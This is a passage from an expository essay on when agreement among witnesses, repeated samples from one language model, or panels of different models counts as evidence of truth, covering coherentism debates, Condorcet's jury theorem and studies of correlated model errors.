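$$P(E_2 \mid E_1, A) = P(E_2 \mid A), \qquad P(E_2 \mid E_1, \neg A) = P(E_2 \mid \neg A)$$

When we don't know whether Smith is guilty, one witness naming him makes it more likely that another will. The chance that a given witness will name him is 0.1 before anyone has spoken and about 0.28 after another witness has named him, because Smith is then more likely to be guilty. If we already knew whether he was guilty, the first report wouldn't change the chance of the second.

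### Copies and shared mistakes

If the second witness repeats whatever the first one said, the second report will match the first whether Smith is guilty or innocent, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.5. Olsson cites a proof by Alvin Goldman that such witnesses add no evidence.

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the extreme case of agreement between sources that aren't independent in section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he imagines someone buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true. If a digit is smudged in the first copy, a second will show what the editors meant to print, but no number of copies can show whether the reporter got the story right.

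Witnesses who have never met may still not be independent. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and one of the innocent ones wore the same coat as the culprit. Nobody knows which one, but every mistaken witness names that person. Each witness is right half the time. If Smith is guilty, $n$ witnesses all name him with probability $0.5^n$. If he is innocent, there is a 1/9 chance that he wore the matching coat, so they all name him with probability $0.5^n/9$. The likelihood ratio is 9 for any $n$, so the probability that Smith is guilty is 0.5 whether one witness names him or a hundred do.

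These are extreme cases. As Olsson points out, a slight influence of one witness on another weakens the effect of agreement without cancelling it.

### Can agreement create credibility?

Lewis insisted on some initial credibility. Laurence BonJour disagreed in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) because he wanted to use the argument for a more ambitious purpose, to defend coherentism about justification. This is the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together and not by resting on a foundation.

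According to the isolation objection to this view, a system of beliefs could be perfectly coherent and have no contact with the world, because coherence is a relation among beliefs. A related objection is that for any coherent system there could be others, equally coherent, that contradict it. Lewis thought that no amount of coherence gives a novel any weight as a record of fact.

BonJour replied using Lewis's own example of witnesses. As long as the witnesses are independent, he wrote, "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required", because enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation. He thought the same held for beliefs that occur to us without inference, such as the belief that there is a red book on the desk. If so, coherence among these beliefs could justify them even if none was justified on its own.

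Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that agreement between two conditionally independent witnesses with no credibility cannot make a claim more probable, if "no credibility" means that a single report leaves the probability of the claim unchanged. If $P(A \mid E_1) = P(A)$, then the witness is equally likely to make the report $E_1$ whether $A$ is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Because the reports are conditionally independent, we can multiply their ratios, and 1 × 1 = 1, so the two reports together also leave the probability of $A$ unchanged. Huemer's proof covered witnesses who say the same thing. Olsson extended it to witnesses who make different claims that support each other, for example that Robert owns a gun and that Robert is a professional criminal.

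If twenty strangers, each as likely to lie as to tell the truth, independently name Smith, he is very probably guilty. This is consistent with the result because these strangers have some credibility. They are right half the time with ten suspects, like the witnesses in the first example. A witness with no credibility would have to be nine times as likely to lie as to tell the truth. Three such witnesses would all name a guilty Smith with probability $0.1^3$. They would all name an innocent Smith with probability $0.9^3 \times (1/9)^3$, which is also $0.1^3$. Their agreement is equally improbable whether Smith is guilty or innocent, so it is not evidence of his guilt.

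Roche suggests that BonJour used "lack of credibility" in a weaker sense, to mean that a report is no more likely to be true than false. On that reading, BonJour was right. If witnesses name the culprit only 20% of the time and their errors are spread evenly over the other nine suspects, each report naming Smith has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/(0.8/9) = 2.25. Five witnesses who agree on Smith then raise the probability of his guilt from 0.1 to about 0.87, and ten raise it above 0.99. Agreement among sources that are usually wrong can therefore be good evidence if each source is right more often than chance and their errors are spread across different answers.

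Roche also denies that Huemer's theorem refutes coherentism. Critics who think it does must assume that coherence has to make truth more probable even for a believer whose beliefs carry no information. Roche thinks it fairer to ask whether coherence makes truth more probable when we know nothing about the believer's reliability and treat "reliable" and "unreliable" as equally likely. If there are more than two possible answers, this assumption already gives each belief some credibility. Olsson had objected that this abandons BonJour's central claim.

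Roche answers in a later paper, *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, that credibility is different from justification. He adapts BonJour's example of Norman, who is reliably clairvoyant but has no reason to think so. Norman's belief that the President is in New York makes it more probable that the President is there. A coherentist can accept this and still say that Norman's belief is unjustified.

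This defends a theory of justification, but it gives little help to someone with an untested source. Treating a source as equally likely to be reliable or unreliable is a starting assumption. Only a comparison with known answers can establish whether a particular model's answers on village railways beat chance.

Poston (2021) gives a different reply in *Coherence & Confirmation*. He accepts the theorem but argues that agreement can change how we treat the individual reports. One night he saw an odd shadow in his son's room. Later his two-year-old said something like "snake", and a few days afterwards his six-year-old said it too. The children often pretended to see animals, so he gave each event no weight by itself. After the third, he noticed the pattern and all three became credible to him as signs of a snake, and a search turned one up.

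Poston compares this to the case of someone who assumes a coin is fair. If she gives fairness a probability of exactly 1, updating by Bayes' rule will never lower it, even after 723 heads in 1,000 flips. He concludes that she should drop the assumption and start again with different probabilities, and that agreement among witnesses can call for the same kind of revision.

Critics reply that an ideal reasoner would have given the shadow and the toddler a tiny amount of weight from the start. Poston answers that such a reasoner may do so but doesn't have to. In practice, on both accounts, the reports count because we now think they respond to the facts. Agreement alone doesn't force that conclusion. Twenty matching answers may well persuade the historian that the model has learned something about the station, but it could have learned a mistake that several websites repeat.

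### Does more coherence mean more probable truth?

Suppose now that the witnesses are independent and have some credibility. In 1994, Peter Klein and Ted Warfield questioned whether the more coherent of two sets of reports is the more probable one. For example, suppose Jane says that Tweety is a bird and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit together badly until Rick adds that Tweety is a penguin. The three claims are more coherent than the first two, but they can't be more probable than the first two alone. Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson answered that Rick's report is also evidence. Once we take it into account, all three claims together can be more probable than the first two were before he spoke.

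The question therefore has to be about probability given the reports. Even then, the answer is no, according to two results that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Both assume that the reports are conditionally independent, that every witness has some credibility, and that credibility is the same in the sets being compared. They also assume that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims and their combinations.

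Bovens and Hartmann (2003) found pairs of sets, each with three claims, where the prior probability that all the claims in a set are true is the same for both sets. After witnesses report the claims, one set is more probable if the witnesses' reliability is low, and the other if it is high. Any measure of coherence has to rank the two sets without taking reliability into account, so it gets some cases wrong.

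Olsson's theorem of 2005 needs only two witnesses who say the same thing. It lets the prior probability of their claim vary, and treats the witnesses' reliability as something we learn about from their reports. Poston describes a simple model from Olsson's work that shows how this can happen. With probability $r$, both witnesses are perfectly reliable. Otherwise both answer at random, and each makes the claim with a probability equal to its prior probability $h$. Given that they agree, the probability that the claim is true is

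$$P(A \mid E_1, E_2) = \frac{r + h^2(1-r)}{r + h(1-r)}$$

Compare agreement on a specific claim, with a prior of 0.1, and on a vague one, with a prior of 0.5:

| Chance that the witnesses are reliable | Specific claim | Vague claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

Tomoji Shogenji's measure of coherence divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. For two identical claims it equals $1/h$, so agreement on the specific claim scores higher (10 against 2). This ranking matches the first row and contradicts the second. A measure with the opposite ranking would fail in the first row. Olsson proved that every measure has this problem if its value for two identical claims can vary.

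Some measures give all cases of complete agreement the same score, and his theorem does not apply to them. One such measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. Olsson had already given a counterexample to it that compares two cases. In the first, two people report that a die came up one. In the second, 99 people report a one, and a hundredth reports "one or two". Agreement is complete only in the first case, but the second gives better evidence of a one.

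Defenders of coherence have several answers. Huemer, who now considers his 1997 refutation of coherentism mistaken, rejects conditional independence as an account of independent witnesses. He instead requires that, given the first report, the second be more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. He also drops the condition that a single report leaves the claim's probability unchanged. In his version, a report leaves it unchanged if the other witness fails to confirm the report. He showed that agreement can raise a claim's probability under these conditions, but not that it must.

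Staffan Angere instead ran computer simulations. For almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set of claims was more probable in most cases, so coherence can still be a useful rule of thumb. The theorems rule out a scale that ranks sets of claims correctly without any information about the source. This limit is consistent with the earlier results for language models, where the error rate of high-agreement answers varied widely with the model and the questions.

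### Is the truth a web?

Some people hope that coherence will be a better guide to truth for language models than it is for witnesses. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that there is a "relatively simple web of truth" in the world and that lies don't fit into it. If so, a model could learn from incomplete and partly false text and still move towards the truth. Queloz (2025) examines this idea in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* He calls truth systematic if true statements never contradict each other and also support each other, so that one can infer some from others.

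If truth is systematic, a model could use inference to fill gaps in what it has learned. Queloz borrows an example from Nicholas Rescher about a three-by-three grid with a single cross in it. Someone who learns that the cross isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row can work out, without being told, that it isn't in the right-hand column. A model could also correct errors by rejecting statements that clash with most of what it has learned.

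Correction is harder, because false statements can support each other too. Queloz imagines a detective whose witnesses have agreed on a false story. The story will probably be exposed eventually, because it will contradict something the detective has established beyond doubt through his own investigation. If he had only these witnesses' statements, the false story might fit them best. Queloz suggests giving special weight to authoritative sources when two webs of statements are equally coherent, and he warns that a model could build a whole web of falsehoods from a single false starting point.

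Widespread misconceptions test the hope, since they appear in many texts and often fit with other things people believe. Models do reproduce them, and *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) takes this as a sign that the training objective does not favor truth as such. Queloz similarly argues that training on next-token prediction rewards coherence only where it helps predict what people wrote, and that training on people's ratings rewards what the raters believe. A model may still learn to use connections between facts because they help it predict text, but how far it does so is an empirical question.

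Queloz's main objection concerns questions of value. He draws on value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, who held that there are many distinct values, that some conflict, and that no common scale settles every conflict. Truthfulness may require you to tell a friend something that kindness requires you to keep to yourself. On the pluralist view, both demands can be real. If truths about values are not systematically connected, a model can't use some of them to infer or correct the others.

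This also affects the consistency checks described earlier. A contradiction between two answers proves that one is false only if the true answers could not conflict. That assumption is safe for dates and election forecasts, but pluralists think it is unsafe for statements about what someone ought to do. On their view, a model that gives conflicting moral advice may have described a real dilemma. Pluralism is disputed, however. Utilitarians measure every value by a single standard, and Kantians hold that real moral duties never conflict. Either view would make moral truth far more systematic than Queloz allows.

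### Anchoring coherence in established facts

One response to the isolation objection is to fix some statements in advance. Philosophers who emphasise coherence have often done something like this by giving a special role to observations or spontaneous beliefs. In *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, Huntsman and Thomas (2025) build on Paul Thagard's version, which a computer can carry out.

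A language model first judges which pairs of statements are consistent and which are inconsistent. This gives a weight $A_{uv}$ for each related pair, for example +1 if the statements are consistent and −1 if they are not. A separate program then divides the statements into an accepted set $U$ and a rejected set so as to maximize

$$-\sum_{u \in U,\; v \notin U} A_{uv}$$

Accepting one of two statements and rejecting the other adds a point if they are inconsistent and subtracts a point if they are consistent. Swapping the accepted and rejected sets leaves the score unchanged. The isolation objection therefore follows from the arithmetic, since the calculation shows which statements belong together but not which group is true.

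Huntsman and Thomas illustrate the method with nine statements about the Netherlands. In all four of the best-scoring divisions, "The Hague is the capital" is on the same side as "Parliament is in The Hague" and "The PM lives in The Hague". The claim about the capital is a reasonable guess given the other two, but it is false because the capital is Amsterdam.

The remedy they discuss is to give priority to data, for instance by requiring the program to accept certain statements. In the example, one such requirement is not enough. If the program must accept "Amsterdam is the capital", it can keep the same four divisions and swap the accepted and rejected sides. It then rejects the true statement about parliament and accepts "Parliament is in Amsterdam". Also requiring it to accept the true statement about parliament rules out all four divisions. A division with a slightly lower score satisfies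 both requirements and accepts only true statements: Amsterdam is the largest city and the capital, while parliament and the prime minister are in The Hague.

Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, applied the method to real and fictional disputes. In *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 US case on school segregation, a psychological experiment with dolls supported two of the claims, which gave a reason to accept the side that included those claims. There was no such outside evidence for the ancient Greek debate between Athens and the island of Melos. The program sorted the claims in that debate into two camps, and Huntsman says the user has to decide which to accept in such cases.

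Anchors therefore play the same role in this method as initial credibility does for Lewis's witnesses, and they have to come from outside the method. The links between statements also need to be right. Huntsman gets them by asking a language model for the whole set of links, usually 25 to 50 times, and taking the median. This reduces random variation but doesn't correct a misjudgment that the model makes every time.

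### Can a coherence engine track truth?

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) take the opposite view to Amodei's. They call transformers, the type of network behind most language models, "coherence engines rather than truth-tracking systems". They argue that such a network learns which words occur together but cannot detect when a fluent continuation is false. They reject Kalai and colleagues' explanation that models guess because tests reward guessing, and they believe only an outside check can eliminate false answers. Their check compares each claim with a structured database and makes the system decline to answer if the claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their experiments.

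The experiments show that an outside check can work, but not that a model contains no information about truth. A system that releases only claims that pass a reliable database check will give few false answers, no matter what produced the claims. The argument from training is also incomplete. Ackermann and Emanuilov note that a model represents "Socrates", "Plato" and "Athens" as closely related because the words often occur together. But the words occur together largely because Socrates and Plato lived in Athens. The people who wrote the text had contact with the world, directly or through others, and the patterns in their writing carry information about it.

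Many models "track truth" on many kinds of question, in the sense that they are more likely to give an answer if it is true than if it is false, as the earlier results on agreement and hidden states show. If tracking truth instead requires a model to guarantee that its answers are true without checking them against anything outside itself, Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that coherence is not enough.

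*Are language models rational?* (2024) adds that whether a model should be consistent may depend on how developers trained it. A model that has only learned to predict text need not be consistent, because the text isn't consistent either. Further training can give a model the function of producing true statements. If such a model also has internal states that work like beliefs and shape its text, contradictions among those states count as failures. A model that should be consistent by this argument may still be inconsistent.

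### Twenty samples as witnesses

Of Lewis's conditions, credibility is often the easier one for the historian's twenty answers to meet. With many possible years to choose from, a model that is right even 20% of the time does much better than chance. But credibility can vary with the kind of question. It fails where the model tends to repeat a popular falsehood, and there the model's answer could make the claim it states less probable.

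Independence is more complicated, because the word has two meanings. Separate conversations at a temperature above 0 give independent draws from the model's distribution. Repeating the question therefore protects the historian against an unlucky draw, much as a second copy of the newspaper protects a reader against a smudged digit.

Lewis's argument requires the answers to be independent given only the truth about the station. These twenty are not, because they all come from one model with one set of training texts. If 1964 is wrong, the first answer of 1964 is a sign that the model tends to give that year, which makes a second 1964 much more probable. The reports of the witnesses misled by the coat were dependent in the same way, because they relied on the same clue.

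How much this matters depends on how often the model holds a fixed false answer. Take questions with ten equally likely answers and a model that has learned the right answer to 45% of them, which it always gives. For 5% it has learned a wrong answer, equally likely to be any of the nine, and always gives that. For the other 50% it picks at random each time. A single answer is right 50% of the time, just like one of the witnesses in the ten-suspect case. If $n$ samples all give the same answer, the odds that it is right are

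$$\frac{0.45 + 0.5 \times 0.1^n}{0.05 + 4.5 \times 0.1^n}$$

The table compares the resulting probabilities with those for independent witnesses and for copies of a single report:

| Matching answers | Independent witnesses | Samples from this model | Copies of one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 20 | almost 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

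Agreement among the first few samples makes an answer more likely to be right because it shows that the model isn't picking at random. After that the probability levels off at 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, the share of the model's fixed answers that are right. For a real model, the accuracy of its unanimous answers gives a rough estimate of this ceiling. On the exam questions that Song and colleagues used, GPT-6.1-sol's unanimous answers were right 78.5% of the time. More samples from the same model cannot raise the ceiling, but a source that makes different mistakes might.

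## Agreement between different models

Samples from one model repeat whatever false answers that model has learned, so a natural remedy is to ask other models, preferably from other companies. If the historian asks four of them and gets 1964 from each, that looks like much better evidence than getting 1964 twenty times from one model. How much better depends on how often different models make the same mistake.

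### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for polling several sources goes back to a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, lists its assumptions. Voters choose between two options, and the majority decides. Each voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, $p$ is above one half, and the votes are independent once the truth is fixed. Then for an odd number $n$ of voters, the majority is right with probability

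$$P_n = \sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

which rises with every two voters added and approaches 1. If $p$ is below one half, the same formula approaches 0, and at exactly one half it stays there. Later mathematicians extended the theorem to more than two options, to voters of unequal ability, and to some forms of dependence.

Take voters who are each right 60% of the time. Three of them are all right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. Now suppose that on 30% of questions all voters copy one shared answer, which is itself right 60% of the time. Each voter is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is right with probability $0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7\,P_n$:

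| Voters | Independent | Copying on 30% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 25 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.88 |

No number of voters can get past 0.88, because on 12% of questions they all copy a wrong answer.

In this example the errors of any two voters have a correlation of 0.3. The same correlation can lower the majority's accuracy more if it has a different cause. Suppose no voter copies another, but each is right 87% of the time on half the questions, which are easy, and only 33% of the time on the other half, which are misleading. Each voter's average accuracy is still 60%, and the correlation is still about 0.3. With many voters, the majority gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy falls towards 50%, below that of a single voter.

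The average correlation therefore doesn't tell us how well a vote will do. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, makes a related point about $\beta$, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. No vote can be right on more than $1 - \beta$ of the questions, since its result is always one of the models' answers, and Chen proves that pairwise correlations do not determine $\beta$. Among 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, every model failed on 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500. That is 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. (With only 17 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, and a few of them could be errors in the answer key.)

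### Polling five open models

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of polling as a guide to truth. It used five models whose weights anyone can download: Google's Gemma-3-4B, OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. The questions, each with two possible answers, were 100 factual questions from BoolQ, 100 commonsense questions from Com2Sense, 100 forecasts of events after the models' training data ended, and 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

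Each model answered each question 25 times at each of two temperatures. The researchers combined the answers within each model, and also pooled all 125 answers that the five models gave at temperature 1. They compared five rules:

- take the majority answer;
- take the answer given with the highest stated confidence;
- weight each vote by its stated confidence;
- weight each vote by how popular the model expects that answer to be;
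- take the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one with more votes than the models predicted.

The last rule comes from research on human crowds, and it can find the truth when most people are wrong. It picks the answer that is more popular than the crowd predicted. Suppose a crowd is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% say yes and expect 95% of people to agree with them. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they expect 80% to say yes because they know most people will get it wrong. The average prediction for "yes" is 92%, but only 80% vote for it, so "no" is more popular than predicted and the rule picks "no".

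None of the rules consistently beat a single answer. The table shows, for three of the question sets, the accuracy of a single answer and then of a majority vote over the same model's 25 answers at temperature 1:

| Model | BoolQ | Forecasts | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1% → 61.0% | 52.6% → 53.8% | 27.3% → 28.7% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 74.0% → 79.9% | 50.1% → 49.3% | 10.1% → 11.7% |
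| GPT-oss-120B | 80.1% → 80.0% | 49.3% → 45.4% | 11.7% → 8.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% → 77.0% | 49.8% → 50.0% | 28.2% → 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% → 69.9% | 51.8% → 52.1% | 21.4% → 20.2% |

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that models' errors are too strongly correlated for polling to work without some outside check. Three of their four question sets are poor tests of this conclusion, so their data support a narrower one.

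On the forecasts, single answers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. At that accuracy, Condorcet's theorem gives no reason to expect voting to help, even if the votes are independent, so the result is little evidence about correlation.

Humanity's Last Exam includes only questions that leading models had failed to answer correctly. This favours yes-or-no questions on which models tend to pick the wrong option, and similar models are likely to make the same mistake. A vote among them should then be right less than half the time, as it was here. The selection could also explain why the surprisingly popular rule did so badly on this set that the opposite of its answer was right 80% of the time. However, an appendix lists this set as the one where the rule brought large gains. With 35 questions, one answer changes the accuracy by almost three percentage points.

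The Com2Sense results look odd. Voting lowered the accuracy of three of the four models tested by 23 to 24 percentage points, for example from 62.5% to 38.9% for GPT-oss-20B. That is only possible if many of the votes that the correct answer lost were fairly close. Close votes should often change winner when the models are sampled again, but the winning answer changed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases. A problem with extracting or scoring the answers seems at least as likely as a real effect of voting.

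On BoolQ, the remaining dataset, voting helped two models by 2 to 6 points and left the others unchanged. The confidence intervals for the votes are 15 to 19 points wide, so the study could easily have missed a real gain. It also tested no closed models and no questions with more than two possible answers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe binary questions as the most favourable setting for polling, but they are the least favourable in one respect, because all wrong votes go to the same answer instead of being split among several.

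### Agreement about nothing

Models might agree on false answers because they learned the same falsehoods. To test whether that fully explains the agreement, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, showed each one to the models and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, so shared knowledge could not produce agreement.

Several pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa as high as 0.35. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected just because both models often choose the same letter, so these models tended to respond to the same string in the same way. Perhaps both pick B when the string contains a B. The pattern was similar at temperatures 0 and 1.

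The control shows that models can agree on questions that have no correct answer. This matters for any question far outside their knowledge, which may include the closing date of a village station. But 0.35 is the highest value for any pair, and some of the five models come from the same developer. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the agreement on real questions has the same cause, since a habit that decides a meaningless choice may have no influence once a model has even weak evidence about the answer.

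### How often two models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared mistakes on a much larger scale, using answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If picked at random |
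|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture gave the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

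The comparison with random picking exaggerates the problem somewhat. Exam writers design some wrong options to be tempting, so even two sources with nothing in common would often choose the same one. Some answers marked wrong are also actually correct. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions in MMLU-Pro on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option marked wrong. In six of the seven, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct, so near-unanimity was good evidence there. These were exceptions, though. All 37 models failed on 160 questions, and the key was right in most cases.

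A newer measurement suggests that models still tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model (90.5%).

Models tend to fail on the same questions, and when they do, they tend to choose the same wrong answer. Both tendencies weaken agreement as evidence. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions. If their errors are independent and evenly spread, they are both right on 49% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 3%, so about 6% of their shared answers are false. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, as on Helm, the share of false answers rises to 10%. If their errors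 also have a correlation of 0.4, it rises to 15%. Even then, a shared answer is more likely to be true than a single model's answer, which is false 30% of the time.

### Do better models err more alike?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the link with accuracy more closely. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers used a measure that corrects for this:

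$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, computed from the probabilities they give to each option. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their errors evenly. For the two models in the example, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. With both effects present, they agree on about 68% of questions, so $\kappa_p$ is 0.16/0.48, or about 0.33.

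Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models, the more similar they were. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Nobody has established the cause. Better models may rule out the obviously wrong options, which leaves them all with the same plausible wrong one.

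This trend is a real concern for anyone who uses one model to check another, but it doesn't mean that agreement becomes less trustworthy as models improve. The number of errors also matters. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether statements are true. If the models wrongly accept false statements at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and these errors have correlation $\rho$, then the share of false statements that both accept is

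$$\text{FA} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two models with error rates of 30% and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors jointly accept 15.3% of false statements. Two better models with error rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.5 jointly accept only 5.5%. But the second model misses a slightly larger share of the first one's errors in the stronger pair (55%) than in the weaker pair (51%).

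Gorbett and colleagues also extended the consistency checks described earlier to pairs of models, which can expose some shared errors even when the truth is unknown. They asked each model about a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must have accepted the same false statement. In the worst case, 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false, and these contradictions were enough to certify that at least 11% were. The method cannot detect a false statement if both models accept it and reject its opposite.

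### When a panel does better than one model

Different models make partly different errors, so comparing a model's outputs with those of a second model can reveal some errors that the first would keep repeating. Tan and colleagues added a second model to their error detector for this reason.

The best evidence for panels of different models comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026). The panel consisted of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, and each model solved every problem once without seeing the others' work. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the panel's most common answer was right 70.0% of the time, compared with 43.3% for a majority vote over 32 samples from Qwen3-235B alone. Stronger models on the panel could explain part of that gap, so Liu also compared panels of distinct models with repeated samples from one model of similar accuracy. The panels still did 12.5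 to 16.7 percentage points better.

Errors correlated at 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. Errors from different models were therefore more independent than errors from repeated samples, but still far from independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reached a less favourable result with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation of errors was 0.39. By the formula for correlated votes given earlier, nine such judges are worth

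$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

independent ones, and no number of them could be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar tasks, the best member beat the panel.

These two studies give enough figures to calculate how strong the evidence is when a whole panel agrees. The "all answers" column refers to the panel's most common answer:

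| Panel | Questions | False, all answers | False, unanimous | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, four models | MATH-500 | 4.4% | 0.5% | 9 |
| Liu, four models | GPQA | 63.1% | 23.1% | 5.7 |
| Liu, four models | MMLU-Pro | 54.2% | 29.8% | 2.8 |
| Kohli, nine models | Sentence pairs | 28.0% | 9.1% | 3.9 |

High agreement within a single model had a likelihood ratio between 0.9 and 2.3 on GPQA, so agreement across models appears to be considerably stronger evidence. The GPQA and MMLU-Pro figures need some caution, however. The panel's accuracy on GPQA was only 37%, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone was right on 63% of a GPQA sample in the audit described earlier. A limit on answer length, or something else in the set-up, may have caused many failures. If so, agreement might depend partly on which problems the models finished.

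The unanimous errors on GPQA were mostly shared conventions. All four models gave a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use, for example, when the question called for another. Liu models such errors with three numbers that one can measure on questions with known answers: the average accuracy $a$, the correlation of errors $\rho$, and the probability $s$ that a model that errs gives the most tempting wrong answer. The chance that all $M$ models agree on that answer is

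$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

The product is the probability that all the models are wrong, and $s^M$ is the probability that they then all make the same mistake. With four models, $a = 0.6$ and $s = 0.6$, the result is about 0.3% if errors are independent and 2.3% if the correlation is 0.47. On real questions, the share of unanimous errors was 0.4% for MATH-500, 3.0% for GPQA and 14.3% for MMLU-Pro.

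Models can also agree for reasons that have little to do with the right answer. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed students' mistakes in transcripts of mathematics tutoring. The models agreed with each other more than the two human experts had before discussing the cases, but they agreed less with the experts' final labels than with each other. The models' majority labels were no closer to the experts' final labels than those of the best single model.

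### What kind of difference helps

Choosing models from different companies is the easiest way to add variety, but it helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families. Pairing models across families instead of within them lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the models' judgments another way, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The effect is small because, by their formula, that drop in correlation reduces false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.2% at error rates of 20%, and pairing with a slightly less accurate model can cancel the gain.

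*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear advantage from mixing model families. Fifteen small models estimated quantities that are hard to look up. Repeated estimates from one model varied independently around that model's average. But the averages of different models were wrong in the same direction on the same questions, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.83 depending on the method.

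How differently two models write may be a better guide to whether they will make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space is saved by compressing two models' replies together rather than separately. The saving is larger when the replies have similar structure. Tieman and Markou corrected this measure for the length of the replies and the characters in them, then used it to choose panels of five models. On ten sets of unrelated questions, these panels gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for panels of equally capable models. The gain is modest, but choosing the panels did not require knowing any correct answers. Choosing models whose replies differed in meaning helped less.

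New information seems to help more than new models. *one axis no brake* studied groups of models that debate multiple-choice questions. When most of the models began with the wrong answer, debate strengthened the mistake. Adding more participants, more varied participants or one stronger participant did not fix this, but giving the models new information before they revised their answers helped. Ma and Zhang's results for a single model fit this pattern, since running programs corrected wrong votes that further reasoning did not.

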